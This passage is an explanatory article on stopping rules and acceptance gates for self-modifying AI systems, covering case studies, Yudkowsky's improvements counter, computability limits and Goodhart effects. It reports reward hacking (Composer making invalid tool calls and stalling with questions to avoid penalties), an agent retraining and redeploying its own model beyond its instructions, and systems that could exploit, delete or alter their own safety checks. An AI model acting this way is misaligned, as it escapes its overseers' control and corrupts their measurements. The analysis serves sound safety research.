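# Stopping rules for systems that modify themselves

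## What a stopping rule is, and how self-modification can break it

A stopping rule determines from measurements of a process whether to stop it or let it continue. Statisticians use such rules to end clinical trials early, and engineers use them to end a neural network's training once its errors on fresh data begin to grow. The rules become harder to trust when the process changes what people are measuring. This happens with self-modifying systems, whose weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training), code, tools, tests or training data change through their own actions or through training they influence.

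The people in charge of a system that modifies itself may want it to halt if a score falls, progress comes too fast, or some measure of danger passes a limit. A stopping rule sets these conditions, and it "fires" when it calls for a stop. If the rule has not fired, all may be well, or the modifications may have changed what the score measures, the tests behind it, or the system's incentive to produce a score that keeps the process going.

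### Systems that change themselves

The simplest case is a program that rewrites its own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started from a single coding agent, a language model inside a Python program that lets it run commands and edit files. The model stayed frozen, and only the program around it could change. In each iteration, an earlier version of the agent read the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its code. The new agent then ran the benchmark. Over 80 iterations, the score on SWE-bench, a collection of software-repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50%. The name refers to the Gödel machine, an older theoretical design that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. Zhang and colleagues relied on test results instead, because they consider such a proof impossible to obtain in practice.

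An agent can also edit the tools and tests it uses to judge its own work. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) deals with agents that rewrite the rules they act on, write tests for the new rules, and use those tests to decide which changes to keep. The same agent then controls "both the optimized object and its verifier".

A model under continual training need not edit anything itself. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model Composer by reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward. The company collects users' reactions to Composer, converts them into rewards and uses these to adjust the model's weights. Cursor can release a new version every five hours. Composer does not write the training code, but its behaviour with users produces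 the training data for its successor, the version that exists after the next modification.

Self-modification can also start without anyone asking for it. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, from September 2026, describes a coding agent assigned to fix an application that gave users wrong answers. The same language model powered the application and the agent. The agent traced the errors to the model, trained it further and deployed the new version for both the application and its own future instances. Its instructions mentioned neither training nor deployment. A team that expects only code edits has no reason to set a stopping rule for training.

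The depth of a change also matters. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent might add a line to its own prompt telling it to run the tests first. It might change the rule that picks examples for its next training run. Or it might change the procedure by which it revises such rules, for example from a direct adjustment to a search over several candidates, and use the new procedure from then on. Pu and colleagues reserve the term recursive self-improvement for this last case, where one revision can affect how the system produces and checks every later one. In their example, the criteria for accepting a change stay fixed and come from outside the agent, which would not be true of an agent that writes its own tests.

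### What a rule consists of

Every stopping rule has an underlying target, the thing people care about, such as real competence or safety. People can rarely measure the target directly, so they choose a metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. They then build a measuring pipeline, which is everything that produces a reading of the metric, including test items, scoring code, judges, logs and reports. A threshold separates the readings that let the process continue from those that end it, and a mechanism carries out the stop.

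Let $S_t$ be the system and $P_t$ the pipeline after $t$ modifications. The reading is $r_t = P_t(S_t)$. If the metric measures danger and the threshold is $c$, the rule fires at the first $t$ for which $r_t \geq c$. In an ordinary experiment the pipeline stays the same throughout, so it needs no subscript. A self-modifying system may change both $S$ and $P$, so a change in $r_t$ could come from either, and we can't tell which from $r_t$ alone.

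The mechanism gets the least attention, and it can fail even when the measurement and the decision work. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had an open model with 27 billion parameters edit its own weights directly, without any training, to repair its failures on mathematics problems. In its first session, the model found that its edit did not help on a broad set of problems and decided to withdraw it. But it put the code for the withdrawal in its final message, and the surrounding software did not run code from final messages in that session, so the edit stayed on disk.

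### Who measures, and what stops

Fan and colleagues ran their experiment under two protocols, which differ mainly in who tests the edits. Under the first, the model tested its edits on practice problems of its own choice and alone decided whether to submit them. A smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, tried its edit only on problems it already got wrong, so its test could not reveal a loss. It submitted the edit, and its accuracy on new problems fell from 47.5% to zero. The 27-billion-parameter model did better in its second session. Its own tests showed a gain of 7.3 percentage points, and on 490 problems that no session had seen, the gain was 1.1 points, which was small but statistically significant. (The two tests allowed answers of different lengths, so the sizes of the gains are not directly comparable.) Under the second protocol, the software around the model tested each edit once,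 on reserved problems the model could not access, and the model then chose whether to submit or withdraw the edit.

*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) defines the evaluator as a set of tasks that the improvement procedure "cannot read, train on, or modify". A test that the system can neither write nor inspect is an external audit. Whether a particular test qualifies depends on how it is engineered, and this can be hard to tell. Under the first protocol, the models' code could open other files on the machine, so Fan and colleagues had to check all 573 code runs from nine sessions to confirm that none had opened the held-out problems. They sealed the environment for the second protocol.

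Many checks in this field never stop the whole process. An acceptance gate examines one proposed change, and if it rejects the change, the system stays as it was and the process continues. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) models a gate as a function that takes the current program and a candidate, always finishes, and returns accept or reject. A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. No gate can be both for programs in general, because of a computability limit related to the halting problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a very simple gate that discards any new agent that fails to compile or can no longer edit code, and the process then continues. In the first eight sessions of the sealed protocol that Fan and colleagues ran, the model withdrew five times, and each time the next session started anyway.

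*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that continue learning after delivery, also treats each update as the thing to be approved, but points out that an authority has to certify a process that can produce new behaviours. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists as an open problem that safety properties verified for single updates may not hold when the updates are combined. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the measured score but lowers the true one. A gate based on the measured score would approve every update in that chain. A stopping rule for the whole process does no better unless it uses something other than that score.

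Some stopping rules don't use a metric. Zhang and colleagues ran their system for a fixed 80 iterations. A session in the weight-editing experiments ended after 20 runs of the model on problems or texts, after about three hours, or after 160 turns, a limit the model had not been told about. There was also a cap of 200 on its code runs. Such limits are hard to corrupt because changes to the model don't affect the count, provided the model cannot alter the counter. But a count gives no information about the target. One session of the 27-billion-parameter model ended because time was up and the next because it had used all its runs, and neither ending indicated whether the edit was good.

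### The improvements counter

An early and unusually concrete proposal combines counting with human judgement. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), written for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), describes how one might build an AI that stays benevolent while it improves itself. One of his worries was a "hard takeoff", a burst of self-improvement that carries a system past human level before anyone can respond. On his account, computing power and the system's skill at rewriting its own code determine when a takeoff becomes possible, regardless of how far the programmers have got with the system's values. They may therefore need the system to slow down and wait while they catch up, which he calls a controlled ascent.

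The trigger is an improvements counter. Yudkowsky imagines a primitive self-improving program along the lines of Eurisko, a program of the early 1980s that revised its own rules of thumb. Creating such a rule adds one to the count, and so does improving a rule, successfully adjusting a parameter or making a discovery. A normal day brings 1,000 of these improvements. In the simplest version, 50,000 within 24 hours cause the program to page its programmers, save its state and shut down. A more general version drops the clock and counts the improvements that no human has validated yet. With the refinements he adds, it works like this:

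| Unvalidated improvements | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | The programmers get an early alert (an optional extra) |
| 50,000 | Self-improvement stops, but the system stays awake and calls the programmers |
| 51,000 | The system saves its state and shuts down |
| 51,050 | Separate emergency code saves and shuts down the system if the earlier steps have failed |

The gap of 1,000 between stopping and shutdown leaves room for automatic learning. He thought shutdown at 50,000 was too extreme, "verging on the adversarial". The backstop at 51,050 is for a moderately intelligent system that can hold the two earlier steps as its own goals but does not yet know all of its own code.

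The program checks the count at every improvement. Yudkowsky argues that an hourly check would not be enough, because a machine with two billion cycles a second might improve itself a great deal in an hour, while a check takes almost no computing time. For example, if the pace of improvement doubles every five minutes, it doubles twelve times in an hour and grows about 4,000-fold, so the count may be far past any threshold by the next hourly check. A check at each improvement detects the crossing at the improvement that causes it, however fast the process runs.

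A programmer resets the count by pressing a switch that validates all changes up to, say, half an hour ago. If the programmers do this at the end of each working day, the rule never fires at the normal pace of improvement. They can also take a two-week holiday, because the normal pace adds only 14,000 improvements in that time. And they can let a fast run continue at 10,000 improvements an hour, which would otherwise reach the limit in five hours, as long as they are watching and keep pressing the switch. So the counter measures how much the system has changed since a person last checked it and was satisfied. The person has to judge whether the changes are safe, because the counter doesn't, so pressing the switch out of habit disables the rule.

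Yudkowsky acknowledges several weaknesses. The count ignores the quality of improvements, so it misses a takeoff that consists of a few very large ones. It also misses a system that reaches general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. He still thinks the device gives 90% of the possible benefit for 10% of the effort. Two more weaknesses arise because the system can change its own code. A system that has not been told what the counter is for may mistake it for a bug and delete it. The safeguard therefore has to trigger before the system gets as far as rewriting everything, and he expects that a limit of fifty normal days' work will probably achieve this. A mature system may also notice that something switched it off for eight hours, or that it can no longer improve itself, and treat this as a fault to repair.

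He concludes that beyond a certain point safeguards must be cooperative, meaning "justified within the goal system". The system itself must believe that too much self-improvement without outside guidance may lead to a bad result. In his example, a further step of growth is normally worth +1,000 to the system, but −100 past 50,000 unvalidated improvements and −10,000 past 51,000. Because only further steps lose value, the system gets no reason to undo the improvements it has already made. Even the hidden emergency code can stay, if a system that later discovers it would agree that its earlier self was fallible enough to need it. Later writers discuss whether an agent free to rewrite itself would keep such a disposition under the term reflective stability.

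He acknowledges that a system that really understands why it should slow down may already have what it needs to get through a fast ascent safely, in which case the rule adds little. He answers that a system can represent the reasons for a request to slow down before it could work them out alone. To do this, it has to treat its stated goals as an imperfect description of something outside itself and believe that it can make mistakes. His argument is about a design, and he had no such system to test it on.

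### The sceptical argument

The counter's troubles are instances of a more general case against relying on stopping rules in self-modifying systems:

1. A stopping rule is only as good as the link between its reading and its target.
2. People checked that link on the system as it was before modification.
3. Modification can break the link, through the metric, the measuring pipeline or the incentives.
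4. The readings alone may not show the break.
5. So a silent rule is weak evidence that it is safe to continue.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute, but in practice the link is often an assumption. Zhang and colleagues state that they assume higher benchmark scores indicate better coding ability and a better ability to self-modify. A link can also be sound but too narrow. In Irregular's experiments, retraining by the agent could remove a refusal that the model had learned earlier. That loss would not have triggered a rule based only on the accuracy of the application's answers.

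Support for premise 2 comes mostly from robotics engineers. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that a claim about a deployed system "can lapse without an obvious failure", and lists fine-tuning and online adaptation among the causes. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) holds that whoever runs a system that revises its own learning procedure must ask whether earlier safety evidence still applies and who may change the safety boundary. It infers these requirements from known failures, and lists testing a self-revising robot over several generations as an open problem. The obvious remedy is to check the link again after each change. The switch on the improvements counter does roughly that, but it requires people to keep up with the system.

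Cursor's model Composer provides two examples of premise 3. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the model had called a tool, such as a file reader, in an invalid way. Jackson and colleagues found that the model had learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for them. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. No data were missing in this second case, and the fault lay in the reward formula. Ordinary training created the incentive in both cases, so we need not assume that the model meant to deceive anyone.

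Most of the disagreement is over premise 4. Pu and colleagues cite a case in which model-written code reviews became more favourable while the quality of the code fell, so someone reading only the reviews would have seen progress. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* treats reliable evaluation as unresolved when the system and its evaluator change together. Cursor's experience points partly the other way. Its team caught the model's habit of asking questions because they were also monitoring how often it edited code, and that rate was falling. Jackson and colleagues also argue that live users are harder to fool than a simulated benchmark, so each attempted exploit becomes a kind of bug report. They make this conditional on the reward capturing what users want, which is premise 1 again. The word "alone" still matters, because Cursor's team found the problem through a measurement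 separate from the reward.

A rule's failure to fire is weaker evidence of safety when the link is more likely to have broken. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has become dangerous, and that an intact rule fires in 90% of dangerous cases and 5% of safe ones. If the rule doesn't fire, Bayes' theorem puts the remaining chance of danger at (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95), or about 1.2%. Now suppose that the modification has also broken the link in half of the dangerous cases, and that a broken rule fires only 5% of the time. If the rule doesn't fire, the chance of danger is now 5.8%. If the link has broken in every dangerous case, the chance stays at 10%, and the rule has provided no information. These figures are invented, but in general the result depends on how often the link breaks in dangerous cases, which are the cases people have the least data on.

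Premises 2 to 4 mostly do not apply to rules that only count steps or time, because a count means the same thing before and after a modification. The conclusion still applies to them, since not having reached a step or time limit was never evidence of safety. The argument also does not undermine the evidence from a rule that does fire. In the same example, with the link broken in half of the dangerous cases, firing still raises the chance of danger from 10% to about 51%.

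## What no automatic check can decide about a program that can read the check

If a system changes quickly, people cannot recheck its stopping rule after every change, so the check would have to be automatic. Computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot work out, limits what such a check can guarantee. This limit applies to checks that must work for every program, however long it runs. Fixing the running time in advance removes the limit but leaves a different problem.

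### Three theorems about programs

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. We could then write a program G that takes a program's text as input and uses H to predict whether that program would finish if given its own text. G then does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is "finishes" and stopping if it is "runs forever". If we give G its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H predicts about that run, so H is wrong. Running a program gives us the answer only if it finishes, because a program that is still running after a year may or may not finish tomorrow.

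Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to other kinds of behaviour. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it and others don't, then no program can always determine whether another program has it. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* is whether a program adds correctly. A program that first runs another program, M, and then adds its two inputs will add correctly if M finishes and never answer if M doesn't, so a perfect test for correct addition would solve the halting problem. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, which are easy to check.

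Stephen Kleene proved the recursion theorem in 1938. It states that for any mechanical procedure that turns one program into another, at least one program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. For example, if the procedure turns each program into one that prints the original program's text, then some program prints its own text. More generally, a programmer can write "take this program's own text and do the following with it" without going in a circle. An agent that can open its own files can use its own text this way even without the theorem.

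An operator can still stop a process at any step by cutting the power, without having to predict whether the program would halt if left to itself. Computing whether a rule fires at a given step is also easy, provided the measuring pipeline always returns a reading. But whether the rule will *ever* fire is a halting problem, because "keep modifying until the reading reaches the threshold" is itself a program that may never finish. A rule meant to fire exactly when the next version is worse or unsafe requires determining what that version does, so Rice's theorem applies.

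### A candidate that runs the gate

Moser and colleagues apply these ideas to acceptance gates. They treat every agent as a program and use a very simple score. A program $p$ has the score $J(p) = 1$ if it eventually finishes and outputs 1 when given the input 0. Otherwise $J(p) = 0$. A candidate $q$ is an improvement on $p$ if $J(q) > J(p)$. The gate $V$ examines $p$ and $q$ and always finishes with an answer, accept or refuse. The proof has six steps:

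1. Suppose that $V$ is both sound and complete.
2. Let $p$ be a program that outputs 0, so that $J(p) = 0$.
3. Write a candidate $q$ that runs $V$ on the pair $(p, q)$, and so finds out whether the gate accepts $q$ itself. If $V$ accepts, $q$ outputs 0. If $V$ refuses, $q$ outputs 1. The recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists.
4. Because $V$ always finishes, $q$ always finishes too.
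5. If $V$ accepts $q$, then $J(q) = 0$. The gate has accepted a change that is not an improvement, so it is not sound.
6. If $V$ refuses $q$, then $J(q) = 1$. The gate has refused an improvement, so it is not complete.

The assumption fails in both cases, so no such gate exists. The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and ranks at least one program above another, such as expected reward or the success rate on a set of tasks. It also works for a team of agents when the update replaces only one of them. The gate in the proof is meant to judge programs by their true score, so choosing a better metric would not avoid the result.

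Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this first result nearly restates Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that is good if refused and bad if accepted, which they see as the formal counterpart of a system that exploits its evaluator. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply the same construction to safety. Their adversarial model runs the safety verifier on its own code, then gives a forbidden output if the code passes and an acceptable one if it doesn't. The equivalent for a stopping rule is a successor that misbehaves exactly when the rule allows it to continue.

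### Search, chance, secrecy and memory

A gate has to judge every candidate correctly. Moser and colleagues show that an easier task is also impossible to do reliably. In this task, a search program only has to return one improvement from a list of proposals if the list contains any, and it is given the code of the generator that produces the list. Their generator proposes a candidate $q$ first, and after that only copies of the current program $p$. The candidate runs the search program on this generator and outputs 0 if the search picks $q$, and 1 if it doesn't. If the search returns $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is no better than $p$. If it returns a copy of $p$, that isn't an improvement either. If it returns nothing, then $q$ outputs 1 and the search has missed an improvement.

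Flipping coins doesn't help. Imagine a gate that uses random numbers and gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time, whatever the candidate. Every run ends, so there are only finitely many sequences of coin flips to consider. An ordinary program could go through them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if it is at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete gate with no randomness in it, and the proof has already ruled this out. (Gates that settle for a small error rate are possible in more limited settings, and the difficulty there is how the errors add up over many rounds.)

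Hiding the gate makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists. The protection also weakens over time, because a proposer that sees which of its changes the gate accepted can learn to predict the gate's decisions, and reviewers' comments make this easier. Only a proposer that gets no feedback and cannot model the gate would be unable to build the candidate deliberately, and Moser and colleagues consider that a strong restriction.

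A gate with memory may treat the same candidate differently at different times. But in any given memory state, it acts like a gate without memory, so some candidate defeats it in that state.

The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a human, because the proof requires a gate that the candidate $q$ can run, and $q$ cannot run a person. This proof therefore sets no limit on human judgement, but doesn't show that it is reliable. The benefit of consulting a human depends on the person actually judging. Someone who approves whatever the test suite approves is part of an automatic gate, like the programmer who presses Yudkowsky's validation switch out of habit.

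### What a time limit restores

The proofs above allow programs to run without a time limit. Real tests have timeouts, which change the result. Moser and colleagues define a bounded score $J_T$, which is 1 only if the program outputs 1 within $T$ steps. They also limit the number of proposals and the time for generating each one. A search program can then run every proposal for up to $T$ steps and return the first whose bounded score beats the current program's. It always finishes, never returns a non-improvement, and never misses an improvement within its limits, as long as "improvement" means a higher bounded score. The limits may differ from case to case, provided the search program can calculate them beforehand.

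The self-referring candidate now runs out of time. If $T$ is 1,000 steps, the search program tests the candidate by running it for up to 1,000 steps. To do the opposite of what the search program decides, the candidate would first have to run the whole search, which takes more than 1,000 steps because it includes this test. The candidate outputs nothing in time, so its bounded score is 0 and the search correctly passes over it. A shortcut would not help, because the search program only records what the candidate does in its 1,000 steps.

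The same approach works for agents that interact with an environment, but only if there are a fixed number of turns, finitely many actions and observations, a cap on computation per turn, and probabilities and rewards that are exactly computable fractions. If the rewards are known only approximately, a program may be unable to tell whether two scores are equal. It can still be cautious by accepting a change only when the approximation shows a gain above some margin.

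The guarantee covers the bounded score, and this is where the chain of misleading updates comes from. Suppose there are six tasks, numbered 0 to 5, and the true score is the number of tasks the program eventually solves. The bounded score counts only those it solves within the time limit. The original program solves all six, but it idles for $T + 1$ steps before each answer, so every answer arrives too late to count. Each update makes one more task fast and gives up on another:

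| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | none | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 0, 1, 2 | none | 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that is perfect for the bounded score accepts all three updates, and a rule that halts the system when this score falls never fires. This happens without anyone cheating or any program referring to itself. A good engineer might approve the first update, which speeds up one task but worsens performance on another.

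Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional test with a larger time budget. Here a limit somewhat above $2T$ lets the late answers count, and the scores are then 6, 5, 4 and 3. If people run this test only on the final version, it gives a score of 3, the same as the ordinary test, so they see no problem. They also need an earlier version, or its score on the longer test, for comparison. A similar chain could also exploit the longer test's limit. It is an open problem how fast the gap can grow when the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

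### Changing only on proof

The theorem rules out a gate that is both sound and complete. Either property alone is trivial to get, since a gate that rejects every change is sound and one that accepts every change is complete. Soundness matters more for safety, because an unsound gate can let a harmful change through, while an incomplete one only leaves the system as it was by rejecting some safe changes.

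The best-known design that gives up completeness is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its assumptions about the environment, and the utility function it should maximize. The searcher looks for a rewrite of the code together with a proof that making the rewrite now yields higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

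A program that leaves its code alone keeps searching for other rewrites, so the proof must also show that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for another one. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function. His looser version accepts any rewrite that provably does not lower expected utility.

Such a machine has to ignore improvements that it cannot prove. Moser and colleagues show that there are infinitely many of these, even for their simple score. A program can list all the provable improvements by generating every possible proof in turn, but no program can list all the true ones. $q$ is an improvement only if the old program scores 0, and it may score 0 because it runs forever. No finite amount of watching can confirm that. Schmidhuber is not troubled by such limits, since humans "cannot do much either" when there is no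 proof. He points out that some proofs should be easy, such as a proof that making part of the proof searcher twice as fast is worth the moment it takes to change the code.

If the axioms describe the hardware wrongly, or the utility function leaves out something people care about, the machine can prove that a harmful change is an improvement. Proofs about successors also run into the Löbian obstacle, which arises when a system has to trust another system's proofs. But the default is cautious, because the machine stays as it is without a proof.

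### Stopping on a budget

These theorems don't rule out a rule that stops the process after a fixed number of steps, because applying it requires no judgment about the system. Melo and colleagues base a design proposal on this, arguing that since nobody can verify arbitrary AI systems, developers should build systems that provably halt.

A single pass through a neural network is guaranteed to end because it consists of a fixed number of operations. A language model that generates text until it produces an end marker has no such guarantee, so developers cut it off after a set length. But an agent that calls the model repeatedly may still run forever, even though each call ends. Melo and colleagues therefore want a limit on the outermost loop. They suggest a global step counter, or a parameter inside the model that forces it into a final state after a certain number of steps. They would keep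 the number of final states small, perhaps around 32, so that human specialists can examine each one.

Melo and colleagues also propose a utility function with a time penalty, $U = R - \alpha e^{\beta t}$, where $R$ is the reward for the state reached and $t$ is the running time. If $R$ never exceeds 100, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ per hour, the penalty exceeds any possible reward after about 46 hours. They say this guarantees halting, but it does so only if the system can stop, acts on this utility function, and leaves it unchanged. A system that halved $\beta$ would double the time to 92 hours.

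Melo and colleagues give the example of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods. A machine that fills a tank until a gauge reads "full" may never stop if the overflow disables the gauge. A time limit would still stop it. They add that a system that always halts may still not be aligned with what people want, but halting makes it possible, in principle, to find out. If a network always halts and takes inputs of $L$ bits, a program could test all $2^L$ of them, but 300 bits already give more inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe. They consider it more practical to filter the outputs. A judge function examines each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a harmless default instead. Writing a judge function that captures what people want remains a problem.

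A budget guarantees that the process stops, but not that it stops at a good moment. In the example with six tasks, a budget of three updates ends with the worst version. If each update had been a real improvement, the same budget might have cut off useful progress. People who use a budget still need a way to decide which version to keep.

The system must also be unable to change the counter. In the Gödel machine, a rewrite may change everything except parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock. Melo and colleagues allow the counter to be stored among a model's parameters, but this offers little protection if the system can edit those parameters. A limit on each session does not limit the number of sessions, and a limit on one process does not cover a successor that the system starts somewhere else, unless the count carries over.

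### Worst cases and ordinary cases

The theorem needs only one bad candidate per gate, so an engineer might object that it concerns highly unusual programs that nobody may ever propose. Moser and colleagues partly accept this, writing that their theorems do not rule out self-improvement or useful gates for restricted settings.

One theorem seems to support the objection. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, studied Turing machines, simple model computers in which a head moves along a tape and reads and writes symbols. For a common version, in which the tape has a left end, they found a fast method that solves the halting problem for almost all programs, with the share approaching 100% as the programs get larger. But the method works only because a randomly chosen program moves the head about at random, and the head eventually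 falls off the end of the tape, almost always before the program has done anything interesting. The proof does not work for tapes that are endless in both directions. For those, they could show only that the method succeeds for at least 13.5% of programs, namely those that contain no instruction to halt. They add that most random strings of C++ code would not compile.

We can infer little about the programs people run from how hard it is to check a typical random program, and even less about self-modifying systems, whose proposals are far from random. A system that learns from earlier verdicts will increasingly propose changes that the gate accepts, whether or not they are improvements. The rate that matters is how often bad changes turn up among these proposals, and we cannot derive it from computability theory.

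Schmidhuber discounts Rice's theorem for a different reason. The theorem deals with functions that have infinitely many inputs, whereas a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime. Melo and colleagues answer a similar argument by saying that finite machines can be checked only in theory. A computer with $M$ bits of memory has $2^M$ possible states, so checking it would take a far larger computer, which would itself need checking.

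The theorems rule out an automatic gate that never errs in either direction on any program, so a vendor who claims to offer one is wrong. But they give no reason to think that a particular gate with timeouts will fail soon. For such gates, the example with six tasks is more worrying than the self-referring candidate because it requires nothing unusual, only a test that leaves out part of what people care about and updates that sacrifice that part.

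### Broader claims of impossibility

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) draws a much larger conclusion from the same mathematics. It argues that strict containment of a superintelligence would require simulating a program that can run every other program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and that this is infeasible. The argument is about predicting harm before it happens, and it does not rule out switching a system off at a preset time.

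Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. His central theorem is that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether its safety status will survive the next modification. Having the same safety status as its successor is a property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so the result follows from Rice's theorem, "applied one level up" in his words. The proof requires that a successor's behaviour depend only on what the current program computes, not on how its code is written, and real code edits often break this condition.

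His larger claims need further premises. One of these claims is that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be certified safe in advance, and that such a system is no longer general. Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure for all programs, but not a certificate for one particular series of versions. The output filter that Melo and colleagues describe is a counterexample. If the model inside always halts and cannot alter the filter, it can change in any other way and every version will still produce only outputs that the judge function approves. A system that has stopped changing can also still be general, just as an ordinary computer can run any program without altering its own design.

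He also argues that using one AGI to supervise another leads to an endless regress, because an adequate supervisor must also be an AGI that modifies itself. His reasoning shows at most that the supervisor must be able to represent everything the supervised system might do. It doesn't require the supervisor to modify itself, and people could keep the supervisor fixed.

For finite machines he relies on other theorems. Against Melo and colleagues, he concedes that a program can check any one finite system by brute force, but objects that a guarantee has to cover every finite configuration the system might turn itself into. By Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, no algorithm can do this for all finite configurations at once. That is correct, but if people cap the system's memory in advance, there are only finitely many configurations to check, which is possible in principle but infeasible in practice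 for any large system. He also argues that such checks are infeasible, using results on how much computation they need in the worst case, but this argument rests on his premise that safety requirements need an especially expressive logical language.

The claim closest to everyday practice is simple to prove and applies to any verifier that checks a finite set of inputs at each stage and passes a system that handles them all correctly. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series of versions that behave well on those inputs and badly on all others, so the verifier passes every version although none is safe. The construction depends on knowing the test inputs in advance. A few fresh inputs drawn at random would expose these versions, though they would probably miss a version that fails on one input in a million.

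He also observes that checking takes time, and that a system which switches to its new version before the check is finished runs unchecked in the meantime. Keeping the old version running until then avoids this but slows progress. He says no general theorem can answer whether any deployed system will in fact evade its verifier, because that is an empirical question.

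## When the metric no longer tracks what it was chosen for

Engineers have long used stopping rules in ordinary neural-network training, where the network changes but the test and the goal stay the same. Their experience shows which conditions a stopping rule needs to work, and therefore which conditions self-modification can remove.

### Early stopping

Before training a network, engineers set aside some examples, called held-out data, that it never learns from. During training, the network's errors on its training examples keep falling, partly because it memorizes them. Its errors on the held-out data usually fall at first and then rise, and the engineers want the version with the fewest held-out errors. Because these errors fluctuate from round to round, the engineers choose a patience window, say three rounds, and stop once that many rounds in a row have failed to beat the best result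 so far. They also save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, after each round and go back to the best one at the end.

Suppose the held-out error over seven rounds is 12%, 9%, 7.5%, 7.1%, 7.3%, 7.2% and 7.6%. With a patience of three, the rule fires after the seventh round, and the engineers keep the network from the fourth.

The method makes three assumptions. The test must stay the same, or its results are not comparable across rounds. The target must stay the same, or the best version by the old standard may not be the best by the new one. Past results must also predict later ones, because stopping after three poor rounds assumes that no better round is coming.

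The assumption about the curve sometimes fails even without self-modification. In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues described "double descent", in which held-out error fell, rose and then fell again as training went on. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks to fill in arithmetic tables and found a much longer delay, which they called grokking. On one task, a network fitted its training examples almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. It showed little sign of handling new examples until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to get nearly all of them right. Stopping after 10,000 steps without improvement would have kept a network that had only memorized its training examples. Most training runs don't behave this way, but the flat part of the curve isn't enough to identify the ones that do.

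A fixed test can also measure the wrong thing. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) studies agents that learn a model of their environment. In five of eight runs with identical code, the agent's performance collapsed while its model's held-out error kept falling. In one comparison, the run with the worst held-out error late in training performed best by far. A patience rule based on that error would have let the collapsing runs continue. In the six-task example, the time-limited score likewise rose while the program lost tasks.

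### Goodhart's law

Trying to raise a metric sometimes breaks its link to the target. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. Goodhart's law is now usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In machine learning, the measure is often a proxy reward, a stand-in for a true reward that nobody can write down exactly.

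*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an example with only five possible outputs. The proxy overrates two low-quality outputs that are rare at first. Without any optimization, the expected true reward is about 0.31. As optimization for the proxy gets stronger, the proxy reward rises throughout, but the true reward rises to about 0.67 and then falls to about 0.40. If the system instead draws more and more samples and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the true reward peaks at about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10.

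*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under quite general conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimization of a proxy gets stronger. A stopping rule based on the true reward could therefore stop at the first lasting fall. But people use a proxy because they can't observe the true reward, and the theorem covers only one fixed proxy and one way of strengthening the optimization.

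### A rule based on an angle

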